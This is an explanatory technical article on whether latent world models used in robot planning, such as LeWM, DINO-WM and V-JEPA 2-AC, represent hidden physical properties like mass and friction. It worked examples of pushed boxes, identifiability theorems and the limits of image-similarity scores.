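# Do latent world models for robot planning encode mass, friction and elasticity?

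## Latent world models and the physics of objects

A latent world model learns to compress a robot's observations, usually camera images, into an internal state and to predict how that state changes when the robot acts. The robot can use these predictions to compare actions before it moves. Suppose it pushes two boxes that look identical but have masses of 0.5 kg and 1 kg, giving each an impulse (force multiplied by duration) of 0.5 N·s. The light box sets off at 1 m/s and the heavy one at 0.5 m/s. On a table with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the light box slides about 17 cm and the heavy one about 4 cm. A latent world model may capture the physics behind this difference, or it may capture mainly the visible layout of the scene, which is the same for both boxes before the push.

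The starting speed is the impulse divided by the mass. Friction then slows both boxes at the same rate, μg or about 2.9 m/s², where μ is the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity, because the friction force increases in proportion to the mass. The sliding distance is v²/(2μg), so half the speed gives a quarter of the distance. Mass affects only the starting speed, and the stopping point alone cannot identify it because the distance also depends on friction. A 1 kg box on a slicker table, with a coefficient of 0.075, would stop after 17 cm, the same distance as the lighter box. It would start at half the speed and take twice as long to stop, so a video can distinguish the two cases but an image of the final position cannot.

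Several physical quantities matter here, and they leave different traces.

- Mass is resistance to a change of velocity.
- The centre of mass is the point about which a body's mass balances. A push aimed through it sets a box sliding without turning it, while a push aimed to one side also spins it. Two boxes of equal mass can therefore move differently if one carries its load at one end.
- Friction is resistance from a surface. In the simple form above it does not depend on speed, and it brings a box to a dead stop.
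- Drag is resistance that grows with speed. In a simulator built by Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, a gliding object's speed decays as e^(−γt), where γ is the drag coefficient. At γ = 2 per second the speed halves every 0.35 seconds or so and never quite reaches zero.
- Restitution, one sense of "elasticity", is the share of speed that survives a bounce. A ball with a restitution of 0.5 rises to a quarter of the height from which it fell.
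- Stiffness, the other sense, is how hard an object pushes back when something presses it. Tan and colleagues compute the contact force as k·d^(3/2), with k the stiffness and d the depth of the overlap between finger and object. Stiffness sets the height and length of the force peak and barely alters the motion that follows, so a touch sensor picks it up far better than a camera.

Position and velocity are state variables, which change from moment to moment. The hidden physical properties are mass, friction, restitution and stiffness. They stay fixed for an object or a scene, and a single image usually does not show them. Appearance sometimes hints at them, as with ice or steel, which is a reason to test with objects that look identical.

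### From images to predicted states

LeWorldModel, or LeWM, has one of the plainest designs among current models, so the steps are easiest to follow there. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built it from two networks. The encoder takes one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, and outputs a latent state z of 192 numbers. The predictor takes the latent state and the robot's action and outputs a guess ẑ at the next latent state. During training the encoder also processes the image that really came next, and the prediction loss is the squared distance between guess and result:

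L_pred = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

Training adjusts both networks to make this distance small. The training data contain images and actions, with no labels for mass or anything else. This kind of model is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), and it predicts the representation of a future or hidden observation instead of its pixels.

LeWM's encoder processes each frame separately, so two boxes that look the same in a frame have the same latent state, even if their masses differ. Information about mass can enter only in the predictor, which combines several frames. In the two object-manipulation tasks that Maes and colleagues used, the predictor reads three frames, spaced five simulator steps apart. If a push that revealed a box's mass happened before those frames, the predictor can use that information only if the push still has a visible effect in them, such as on the box's speed.

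The prediction loss also has a trivial solution. If the encoder outputs the same 192 numbers for every image, the predictor can repeat them and bring the loss to exactly zero, but the latent state carries no information. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this complete collapse and distinguishes it from dimensional collapse, in which the latent states vary but only within a small subspace of the latent space. Earlier JEPA training used heuristics to avoid collapse, such as taking the prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

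Their replacement is a regulariser, an extra term in the loss, with the name SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation). It pushes the latent states of a training batch toward a round, bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in all directions. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions directly is hard, so SIGReg projects it onto many random lines, 1,024 of them in LeWM. Each projection is a list of single numbers, and a standard statistical test measures how far that list departs from a normal distribution with variance 1. The average departure is the penalty. A collapsed encoder projects to a single spike on every line and pays heavily. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a cloud that matches the bell curve along every possible line also matches it as a whole. LeWM's complete loss is

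L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

where Z is the batch of latent states and λ, the weight of the penalty, is 0.1 by default.

SIGReg's guarantee is weaker for a finite batch than in the theorem. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, constructed batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions, confined them to a subspace and then optimised them to pass the test. SIGReg accepted every batch that occupied only 48 dimensions and 90 percent of those that occupied 32. Larger batches improved detection, but more random lines did not. For vectors confined to r of d dimensions, the variance along a random line varies from line to line by 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)), which is 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. Sampling noise alone produces a variation of about 2 divided by the batch size, or 0.008 with 256 vectors, so the defect is hard to distinguish from noise. LeWM trains with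 128 clips per batch and 192 dimensions, and by the same formulas a latent state confined to half its dimensions would be hard to detect in any one batch. SIGReg does rule out the constant solution, but it is less certain that every dimension ends up carrying information. The penalty also does not depend on what the dimensions encode, so latent states can have the required distribution without encoding mass.

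Freezing a pretrained encoder also avoids the problem. Because the encoder's weights no longer change, the prediction targets cannot shrink to a constant, and only the predictor has to learn. But the predictor can forecast only what the frozen features retain. If an encoder trained on photographs discards a slight difference in motion between two frames, training the predictor on robot data will not recover it.

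### Five models

Much of the evidence concerns five models, which differ mainly in what shapes their latent states.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct its inputs and predict rewards, the task scores used in reinforcement learning. Its recurrent memory could in principle retain evidence from an early push. It chooses actions with a separately trained policy network and does not search over plans when it acts.

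*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains an agent to predict the next latent state, the reward and the sum of later rewards, without reconstructing observations. The agent then plans for high reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but describes robustness as an open problem.

The other three models train their predictors without rewards. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a predictor on top of DINOv2, a frozen image encoder that outputs one feature vector for each patch of the image. LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together from pixels. It has about 15 million parameters and takes a few hours to train on a single GPU.

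V-JEPA 2-AC is the largest of the three. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The latent state for one frame is a grid of 256 vectors with 1,408 numbers each. This is more numbers than the image itself contains, so the state is "compact" only in a loose sense. Like LeWM, V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately when it predicts the effects of actions.

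The training tasks of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 partly protect them against collapse, because a model can't reconstruct different images or predict varying rewards from a constant latent state. But their latent states depend on which rewards the designers chose. *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) treats DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC as two versions of one method that combines a frozen encoder, a trained predictor, and a planner that measures distance to a goal in the latent space.

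### Planning toward a goal image

To give LeWM, DINO-WM or V-JEPA 2-AC a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired result, say the box at a mark 17 cm away. The encoder turns this picture into a goal state z_g and the current camera image into a starting state. For any candidate sequence of actions, the predictor then computes the next latent state, takes its own output as the next input, and continues to the end of the sequence. Such a chain is a rollout. The cost of the candidate is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal:

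C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

with H the number of steps. LeWM and DINO-WM use this squared distance, and V-JEPA 2-AC sums absolute differences instead.

With all three models, a planner can use the cross-entropy method (CEM) to find an action sequence with low cost. The planner draws a few hundred action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution, runs a rollout for each, and keeps those with the lowest cost. It then adjusts the distribution's mean and spread to match the sequences it kept and draws again. LeWM's planner draws 300 sequences, keeps 30, and repeats this up to 30 times in Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. With five predictions per rollout, one plan can take up to 45,000 predictions. The predictor works on only 192 numbers at a time, and Maes and colleagues report that the whole search finishes in under a second. CEM is not guaranteed to find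 the best plan, and errors accumulate along a rollout, so the robot carries out all or part of the plan, takes a new image and plans again.

The light box needs a push of 0.5 N·s to reach the mark, and the heavy box needs 1 N·s. Both have the same goal picture and goal state, so the cost contains no information about mass. The two plans can differ only if the rollouts do. If the predictor gives both boxes the same rollouts, CEM chooses the same push for both. If that push is right for the light box, the heavy one stops about 13 cm short. A robot that replans may still reach the mark by looking again and pushing again.

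### The premise and the doubt

Tan and colleagues call it a central premise of the field that predicting the future encourages a model to internalise the physics of its environment. Predicting where a sliding box will stop requires knowing its speed and the friction under it, and predicting its speed after a push requires knowing its mass. By this reasoning, a model trained to predict well should come to represent these properties even if its training data doesn't label them.

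Meta, where Assran and many of the V-JEPA 2 team work, explains the idea by comparing it to human physical intuition. In *Our New Model Helps AI Think Before it Acts* (2025), Meta says people develop this intuition by observing the world and building an internal model of it. For example, everyone can predict that a tossed tennis ball will come down. Meta adds in its technical announcement that young children can do this before they speak in full sentences.

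Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, was nearly 98 percent accurate on IntPhys, a test of distinguishing physically possible videos from impossible ones, while a well-known model that predicts pixels did little better than chance. Maes and colleagues could also read the positions of objects out of LeWM's latent states. A model can do well on both counts without estimating any particular object's mass, because a ball that vanishes behind a screen is impossible whatever it weighs, and an object's position is visible in the image.

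Latent world models may not encode mass, because a latent state keeps only some of the information in the images. Assran and colleagues present this selectivity as the advantage of the JEPA approach: the model represents what it can predict, such as the path of a moving object, and leaves out what it cannot, such as the exact place of every blade of grass. It is unclear whether a hidden mass counts as predictable. Before the first push, nothing in the images reveals the mass, so the model cannot predict its effect. Afterwards the object's motion does reveal it, but retaining that information helps in training only if later motion in the training data depends on the mass enough to change the loss, which may not be the case.

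*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) raises the related concern that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it does not preserve hidden state and causal structure. The team concludes that understanding should come first and prediction should serve it. The opposite position, that enough prediction produces understanding, also remains reasonable until someone measures what a given model contains.

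### Three senses of "encode"

The statement that a model "encodes" mass can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Tan and colleagues distinguish these meanings and give a measurement for each.

A property is recoverable if the observations contain enough information to work it out. With a video of the slide and a known impulse of 0.5 N·s, the mass of each box can be calculated by dividing the impulse by the box's speed, so a box that moves off at 1 m/s has a mass of 0.5 kg. A still image is not enough to find the mass, and neither is a video if the strength of the push is unknown. Physion++, a video benchmark used as part of the evaluation in *PhysMind* (2026), requires this kind of inference. In one of its scenes, a rolling ball hits an object, which gives evidence of the object's mass. A curtain then hides the scene while the objects change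 places, and the model must predict whether two of them will touch in the new arrangement, which depends on the same mass.

Tan and colleagues measure recoverability by training a separate network to estimate a physical property from the raw observations. They score the estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. The score is a reference point rather than an upper limit, because a better estimator might score higher.

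A property is readable if a probe, a small model trained on the latent states of a network whose weights are frozen, can extract it. The probe is often just a weighted sum, and its R² is the readout. A low readout alone does not show a flaw in the world model. If the observations never revealed the mass, the model had nothing to store, and the problem is in the data or the sensors. Even when recovery is high and readout is low, the latent state may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

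A model uses a property if its predictions change with that property as the real outcome does. The true sliding distances of the two boxes differ by about 13 cm. Suppose a model predicts 12 cm for the light box and 9 cm for the heavy one. Its predictions differ by 3 cm, so its forecast dependence on mass is a little under a quarter. Tan and colleagues compute the same kind of ratio by regression over many simulated trials, holding the starting state and the other properties constant. A ratio of 1 means the forecast responds to the property as strongly as the physics does, and 0 means the forecast does not change with the property. The ratio is negative when the model predicts a longer slide for the box that actually slides less.

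A latent state may contain the mass in a form that any probe can extract, even if the predictor doesn't use it and computes the same slide for both boxes. A predictor may also respond to mass through a combination of numbers that no simple probe finds. Only the predictions affect which push the robot at the table chooses, because CEM uses them to rank the candidates.

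## What training on prediction can teach

Training makes a model's predictions depend on mass only if that dependence lowers the loss, and under squared error there is an exact formula for how much it can. Let y be the quantity to predict, such as the distance a box slides, and let c stand for everything the predictor receives, meaning the recent frames and the action. For any prediction a,

E[(y − a)² | c] = Var(y | c) + (E[y | c] − a)²

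The first term does not depend on a. The second is zero when a equals E[y | c], the average outcome over all cases that share the same c. This conditional mean is therefore the best prediction.

Before the push, the two boxes have the same c, because their pictures and the 0.5 N·s impulse are identical. If the training data contain both boxes equally often, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average of 17.0 cm and 4.2 cm, or about 10.6 cm, where neither box ever stops. This prediction is always wrong by 6.4 cm, so its mean squared error is about 41 cm². A model that always predicted 17 cm would be right half the time, but its mean squared error would be 81 cm², so training moves it toward 10.6 cm. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) makes the same argument for any deterministic predictor that faces two possible futures, and adds that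 minimizing absolute error leads to the median instead of the mean. Absolute error doesn't help with two equally common boxes, because every prediction between 4.2 and 17 cm then has the same average absolute error.

Now suppose the predictor also has access to a property θ, here the mass. Its best prediction becomes E[y | c, θ], and by the law of total variance the loss falls by

E[Var(E[y | c, θ] | c)]

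With c held constant and θ varying as it does in the data, the inner term is the variance of the average outcome. The outer E averages this variance over all contexts. The result is the full 41 cm² for the two boxes and zero for a property that doesn't change the average outcome. Tan and colleagues use this argument to explain why stiffness could be read from their models only when the models had to predict touch.

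The gain also depends on the training data. If such pushes make up one example in a hundred, the gain averages 0.4 cm², and training has every other source of error to reduce as well. The prediction horizon matters even more. Suppose two boxes both slide at a visible 1 m/s, one on the table with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and one on the slicker table with 0.075. One video frame later, after 1/30 of a second, their positions differ by 0.12 cm, and ignoring friction adds only 0.004 cm² to a model's squared error. Once both boxes have stopped, at 17 and 68 cm, ignoring friction adds about 650 cm². Training on the next frame alone therefore rewards a model very little for representing friction, even though friction largely determines where the boxes stop, which is the outcome that matters for planning.

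These figures are in square centimetres, but LeWM computes its loss between latent states, whose contents depend partly on its encoder. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* that if the latent states keep a standard normal distribution, minimising the prediction loss is the same as maximising the variance that the predictor can account for. An encoder with limited capacity therefore achieves a lower loss by representing the robot's arm, which is easy to predict, than by representing where a box comes to rest when nothing reveals its mass. DINO-WM's encoder is frozen and cannot adapt in this way, so its predictor can only predict the average of the possible outcomes.

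A model that predicts several futures doesn't have to average them. *Branch-JEPA* (2026) outputs a set of weighted latent futures, on the grounds that a single one suffices only when the history and the action determine the next state. Such a model could give 4 cm and 17 cm equal weight, which represents the uncertainty better than their average does. But it still could not identify which box is on the table without evidence in c.

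### Which events reveal which property

The evidence has to come from motion, and each kind of motion reveals only some properties.

| What the video shows | Relation | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object at rest | none | position and shape | mass, friction, restitution |
| A free slide on a level surface | deceleration = μg | friction | mass, restitution |
| A short push with a known impulse J | Δv = J/m | mass | restitution |
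| A collision between two free objects | m₁Δv₁ = −m₂Δv₂ | the ratio of the masses, restitution | each mass by itself |
| A bounce off a fixed wall | speed after = e × speed before | restitution e | mass |
| A spinning object in the air | rotation about the centre of mass | centre of mass | total mass |

Mass cancels out of the equations for a free slide, so a model cannot learn an object's mass from free slides alone, even if it is trained on a thousand hours of them. Restitution affects motion only in collisions, so a model that watches a ball fall has no basis for predicting the height of the first bounce. Once it has seen that bounce, it has a good basis for predicting the second.

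One frame gives positions, two give velocities and three give accelerations, so in principle three frames of a slide are enough to determine friction. In practice, friction's effect may be too small to detect. If an image 224 pixels wide covers a metre of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 mm. At 30 frames per second, friction shortens the box's movement from one frame interval to the next by only 3.3 mm, which is less than a pixel. With frames 0.1 seconds apart, the difference is 29 mm, or between six and seven pixels. Determining the mass also requires a push of known strength in the history, because the motion alone gives only the ratio J/m.

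Mass doesn't help predict how the box slides after a push, because the box's speed is visible and its deceleration doesn't depend on mass. Mass becomes useful again only when the robot pushes the same box a second time. Training therefore rewards a model for retaining the mass only if a training clip contains two pushes and the model's memory at the second push still includes the first. If the box is at rest in all of LeWM's three frames, they don't include the first push, so LeWM's best prediction for the second is again 10.6 cm.

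Whether a model learns about mass also depends on how the robot is controlled. Many robots take position commands, and a stiff position controller applies whatever force the motion needs. A hand that sweeps across the table at 0.5 m/s moves both boxes at 0.5 m/s, and when it stops, both slide on for the same 4 cm. Mass has no visible effect in such data, so a model can ignore it and predict the outcome just as well. Mass would matter if the robot had to strike a box instead of sweeping it along.

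Engineers know this problem from system identification, the estimation of a system's equations from its inputs and outputs. A parameter can be estimated only if the inputs vary enough to make the system behave in a way that depends on it. Engineers call this variety excitation. A robot that nudges boxes too gently to overcome static friction learns nothing about their masses, however many times it pushes them. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, argue that most current training data has this weakness. Different physical systems can produce the same observations but respond differently to an action. More passive video does not distinguish these systems, although rich interventions or strong physical priors can. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) extends the point to evaluation with an example of two laws that fit the same observed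 circular motion. Both laws would score equally well on a test set that contained only this motion, however large the set was.

### Physics that never varies

If every box in the training data weighs 0.5 kg, representing mass in the latent state does not improve prediction. The model can still predict slides accurately by learning that a push of J newton-seconds produces a speed of 2J metres per second. The predictor's weights can store this factor of 2, which is one divided by the mass, as a constant, so the latent state does not need to encode it. R² is also undefined for a mass probe on this data, because it divides by the variance of the true masses, which is zero.

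Such a model has learned something about mass, but its predictions do not adapt when the mass changes. Given a 1 kg box, it predicts a slide of 17 cm, but the box stops after 4 cm. Slight variation in mass in the training data changes little. With equal numbers of 0.48 and 0.52 kg boxes, ignoring mass adds less than 2 cm² to the mean squared error, compared with 41 cm² for the original pair. If all the heavy boxes in training are dark, a single frame reveals the mass, and the model can predict both slides correctly from colour, but it will then be wrong about a light box painted black.

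Whether the latent state needs to include mass depends on what the model has to predict. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) defines "task closure" as the smallest set of coordinates that suffices to answer a given family of queries over a given horizon and data distribution. Position and velocity are enough to predict free slides on one table. If the tables differ, the model also needs friction, and if the robot repeatedly pushes boxes of different weights, it needs mass too. Good images aren't enough to determine which coordinates the model needs, because a single image may not show them all. The paper gives the example of a sinusoid. Its value at each moment is a single number, but predicting its future takes two, because the same value occurs on the way up and on the way down.

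### Hidden parameters as a decision problem

The formal setting for physics that varies between objects but not over time is the hidden-parameter Markov decision process, which Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, introduced. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ from the current state s and action a. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris add a parameter θ to the transition function:

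T(s′ | s, a, θ), with θ drawn from a distribution P_Θ

The hidden parameter θ is drawn at the start of each task and stays fixed until the next task begins. For example, θ could be the weight of a bat or the amount of liquid in a cup. This makes the agent's problem easier than with hidden variables in general, because it only has to narrow down one fixed value as evidence comes in.

Their experiments also illustrate the conditional-mean argument. In cartpole, where a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, they varied the pole's mass and length and compared a model that infers these hidden parameters with a single model trained on pooled data from all the poles. For changes in the pole's angular velocity, which depend on its mass and length, inferring the parameters cut the squared error by a factor of six. The total error fell only from 2.7 to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, because most of it came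 from the pole's angle, and the angle's change over one step depends on the current angular velocity, regardless of the pole's mass. The total error therefore barely reflects the benefit of inferring the hidden parameters.

In cartpole, the best policy is nearly the same across physical parameters, since the right move for a pole that falls to the left is to push the cart left. But in the acrobot, a double pendulum that has to swing itself upright, a policy learned for one pair of masses generally does badly on another. The agent with hidden parameters came close to optimal performance on the acrobot within five episodes, while an agent that started from an averaged model took 15.

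An agent in this setting can keep a belief, a probability distribution over θ, and update it after every step. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes this link to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, in which the agent bases its decisions on the belief. Before the first push, the belief would assign equal probability to the box weighing 0.5 kg and 1 kg, and one well-measured push would show which is right. Such an agent may therefore give the box a small test push first. A planner that searches over rollouts of a single average future has no reason to do this, because those rollouts don't represent the possibility of learning the mass.

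*Learning World Models With Hierarchical Temporal Abstractions* (2024) applies the idea to learned latent dynamics. Its model represents the hidden parameters with a separate vector, which stays constant over a stretch of the trajectory. LeWM, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC have no such vector.

### What the identifiability theorems assume

Several recent theorems give conditions under which every model perfectly trained on prediction must recover the true variables of a world, up to a harmless change of coordinates such as a rotation. The variables are then called identifiable.

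Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world with independent, normally distributed variables z. From one observation to the next, each variable keeps a share ρ of its value, with ρ between 0 and 1, and receives fresh noise η:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

An unknown function g turns these variables into an image, x = g(z). The encoder has to give successive images similar latent states, while SIGReg keeps the distribution of those states normal. Klindt and colleagues proved that the best encoder recovers z up to a rotation or reflection. This is because a linear feature of z has a correlation of ρ between successive observations, a quadratic feature ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9 these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any curvature in the encoding raises the loss. They also proved that for worlds of this type, with independent variables and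 additive noise, this recovery is guaranteed only if the variables are normally distributed.

Robot data often doesn't meet that condition. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the assumed distribution, the encoder recovered them with an R² of up to 0.95. On recordings of a trained policy that reached for targets, the overall score never exceeded 0.5. A linear readout of each joint did better, reaching about 0.8 at the best frame spacing. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk, which is nearly the opposite of expert demonstrations.

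Hidden mass is outside the theorem for a more basic reason. Each x is a single image, and the two boxes produce the same one, so no encoder can undo g. The theorem also requires ρ to be below 1, but a box's mass does not change between frames. This second violation might even help, because the objective extracts the slowest-changing features, and a property that stays constant within a clip but differs between clips is perfectly predictable. If the encoder's input revealed mass, the loss should favour encoding it. But the constants visible in a single frame are the lighting, the camera angle and the texture of the table, and the loss favours encoding those too.

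Zhang and colleagues bring in actions. In their world

z′ = Az + Ba + ξ

where a is now the action, the matrix A describes how the state develops by itself, B describes the effect of actions, and ξ is noise. They proved that a perfectly trained model recovers both the state and these dynamics, up to a rotation or reflection, if two conditions hold. One concerns predictability. With each variable scaled to a variance of 1, the state and action together must predict some share of the variance in every direction, and the smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. If the most predictable part of the scene is 95 percent predictable, the least predictable part has to be more than 90 percent predictable. This is a strict demand, but in their experiments errors changed smoothly across the boundary, so the condition is sufficient and probably not necessary.

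The other condition, a form of excitation, is that actions must vary even when the state is the same. Suppose the true rule is z′ = z + a and the robot always chooses a = −0.5z. Then every observation satisfies z′ = 0.5z, and a model that ignores actions fits perfectly. Adding random variation of size σ to the actions removes the ambiguity in theory, but Zhang and colleagues constructed predictors whose error on new actions is 1/σ² times their excess error on the training data, or 100 times at σ = 0.1. In their experiment without random variation, models accurately predicted the results of recorded actions but made large errors on other actions, and a planner that relied on them missed its goals.

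A push changes the velocity by J/m, so 1/m is an entry of B. The theorem covers constant physics, so in that case it guarantees that the predictor learns the right factor in its weights. If the mass varies from box to box, 1/m becomes a hidden variable that multiplies the action, and a linear model cannot represent that product. Its best single value is the average of 2 and 1 per kilogram, which predicts a starting speed of 0.75 m/s for both boxes. A box sliding from that speed stops after 9.6 cm. This differs from the average of the two true distances because distance grows with the square of speed, so a rollout that averages at every step can miss the average outcome too.

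*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) drops the assumption of linear dynamics and recovers each variable separately, up to a rescaling that may be nonlinear. For d variables, the method needs 2d + 1 actions whose effects differ sufficiently, so a scene with six variables needs 13. It still requires an invertible g. Liu, Huang and Shi say that exact recovery is otherwise impossible in general, because distinct states may produce the same observation. One way around this is to let x be a short clip instead of a single image. A clip of a box being given a known push determines the box's mass, but a clip of the same box at rest doesn't, so the map is invertible only for clips that contain the revealing event.

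Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, ask about physical constants directly. They assume one moving quantity z, such as the angle of a pendulum, that obeys

z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0

where γ₁ sets the damping and γ₀ the restoring force. An encoder turns each frame into one number, and training fits an equation of the same form to these numbers. Wang and colleagues proved that the fit recovers the true γ₁ and γ₀ if the videos show each position in some range at three different velocities. The encoder might have distorted the position by some smooth curve, but any distortion has to satisfy an equation that is quadratic in velocity, and a quadratic with three different solutions must be zero everywhere. That leaves only a straight line.

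One clip is enough to identify the constants of a pendulum whose swings shrink slowly, because it passes the same points at ever lower speeds. A heavily damped pendulum returns slowly to rest without swinging, and identifying its constants takes three clips with different starts. In a simulation where both constants were 4, three suitable clips gave estimates of 4.02 and 4.04, while three unsuitable ones gave 2.35 and 2.76. On real videos of pendulums 0.45, 0.90 and 1.50 m long, the method estimated lengths of 0.50, 0.97 and 1.60 m.

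This result comes closest to the question of hidden properties, but it doesn't cover a push, a bounce or a box that friction brings to a stop, because its equation has no external force and requires smooth motion with resistance proportional to speed. A follow-up by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video*, allows many nonlinear forces and would cover the box while it slides in one direction. Its formulas give the box's deceleration, μg, in the encoder's own units, and converting it to metres requires one known length in the scene. Mass is harder to get. For a block on a spring, γ₀ is the stiffness divided by the mass, and γ₁ is the damping divided by the mass, so a block with twice the mass, stiffness and damping moves in exactly the same way. A push of known strength would reveal the difference, but no video of the blocks swinging freely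 can.

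## What image similarity and benchmark success show

Published evaluations of world models mostly report how closely the predicted images resemble the real ones and how often a robot that plans with the model reaches its goal. Both scores could give only indirect evidence that a model encodes mass or friction. A model that wrongly predicts that the heavy box will slide 17 cm will show the box in the wrong place in its predicted images, and a planner that uses this model will push too gently. The strength of the evidence depends on how much such a mistake lowers each score.

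### Four image scores

To compare images, researchers first train a separate decoder that turns the predicted latent states into pictures, so the score also depends on the decoder. Terver and colleagues decode each frame on its own because a powerful video decoder can produce convincing footage even when the latent model is less accurate.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) treats every pixel alike. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, let MSE be the mean squared difference between the predicted and the real pixels. Then

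PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

in decibels (dB), so an MSE ten times smaller adds 10 dB. PSNR rewards a small average error, wherever in the image the errors are.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small neighbourhoods. In the version that *SceneMemBench* (2026) sets out, a window 11 pixels wide moves across both images, and each position gets the score

(2μ_g μ_r + C₁)(2σ_gr + C₂) / ((μ_g² + μ_r² + C₁)(σ_g² + σ_r² + C₂))

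Here μ_g and μ_r are the mean brightness of the generated and the real patch, σ_g² and σ_r² are their variances, σ_gr is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable. SSIM is the average of this ratio over all positions and equals 1 for identical images. It is higher when the generated image matches the real one in brightness, contrast and pattern in each neighbourhood.

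Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a pretrained image network and adds up weighted differences between the network's internal features for each. An image gets a lower, and therefore better, score when it is sharp and its shapes and textures resemble those in the real image.

Mask overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), ignores the background. It divides the number of pixels that the predicted and real objects share by the number that at least one of them covers. A perfect match gives 1, and no overlap gives 0.

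PSNR and SSIM can both improve when a prediction gets blurrier. In *Dexterous Tactile World Model* (2026), blurring a model's predicted video raised its PSNR from 14.94 to 15.30 dB and its SSIM from 0.535 to 0.571, while its LPIPS worsened from 0.412 to 0.625. This happens because, as with the 10.6 cm prediction that matches neither box, a faint smear over several possible positions has a lower squared error than a sharp object in the wrong one.

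### A ball in the wrong place

The cost of a physical mistake is easy to calculate. Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 50,176 in all, with a ball that covers 60 pixels and differs from the background by 0.6 in brightness. Suppose a model predicts everything else perfectly but puts the ball in a wholly wrong place. Sixty pixels then lack the ball where it should be, and sixty others show it where it should not be. Each has a squared error of 0.6² = 0.36, so

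MSE = 120 × 0.36 / 50,176 ≈ 0.00086

and the PSNR is about 31 dB. Making the whole image too bright by 3 percent of the scale would cost about the same.

The ball is about 9 pixels wide, or 4 cm if the image covers a metre of table. Once the predicted ball no longer overlaps the real one, the error stops growing, so a miss of 5 cm and a miss of 80 cm both give 31 dB. Leaving the ball out gives 34 dB, because only 60 pixels are wrong. Showing a half-transparent ball at both the predicted and real positions gives 37 dB.

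SSIM barely changes either. On a plain background, fewer than 2 percent of the windows touch the ball in either position, so the average stays above 0.98 even if all of these windows score zero. IoU exposes the mistake by falling to zero, but it is zero whether the ball is off by 5 cm or 80 cm. Telling these errors apart requires measuring the distance between the predicted and the real ball.

A drop this size is comparable to the differences between published models. On Wall, a task in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door, Zhou and colleagues report SSIM values from 0.983 to 0.997 for five models. LPIPS separates the models more clearly: on Push-T, it is 0.007 for DINO-WM and between 0.039 and 0.063 for the other four, while SSIM ranges only from 0.950 to 0.985.

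### Plausible pictures and failed tasks

In *Slot-MPC*, Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) compared DINO-WM with their own model on four simulated tasks: pressing a button, pulling a lever, stacking two blocks and placing a square nut on a peg. Slot-MPC represents a scene with four vectors called slots, ideally one for each object and one for the background. Its planner compares the predicted slots with those of the goal image. Both models received only camera images and had to complete whole episodes.

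| Task | Slot-MPC: PSNR (dB) | Slot-MPC: SSIM | Slot-MPC: LPIPS | Slot-MPC: success | DINO-WM: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 35.92 | 0.977 | 0.0037 | 64% | 0% |
| Lever Pull | 23.83 | 0.842 | 0.0426 | 52% | 0% |
| Stack | 32.83 | 0.980 | 0.0146 | 42% | 0% |
| Square | 25.51 | 0.919 | 0.0354 | 22% | 0% |

Spieler and colleagues computed the same image scores for DINO-WM and describe its predictions as visually plausible, but the model completed none of the 50 episodes on any task. It did better over short stretches, succeeding on Button Press in 56 percent of trials with a goal 25 steps away and 28 percent with a goal 50 steps away. In one of the longer trials, the predicted frames show a pressed button while the real arm misses it to the right. Slot-MPC's image scores don't closely match its success rates either. Its SSIM is highest on Stack and lowest on Lever Pull,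 but it succeeds more often on Lever Pull. The tasks differ in difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive.

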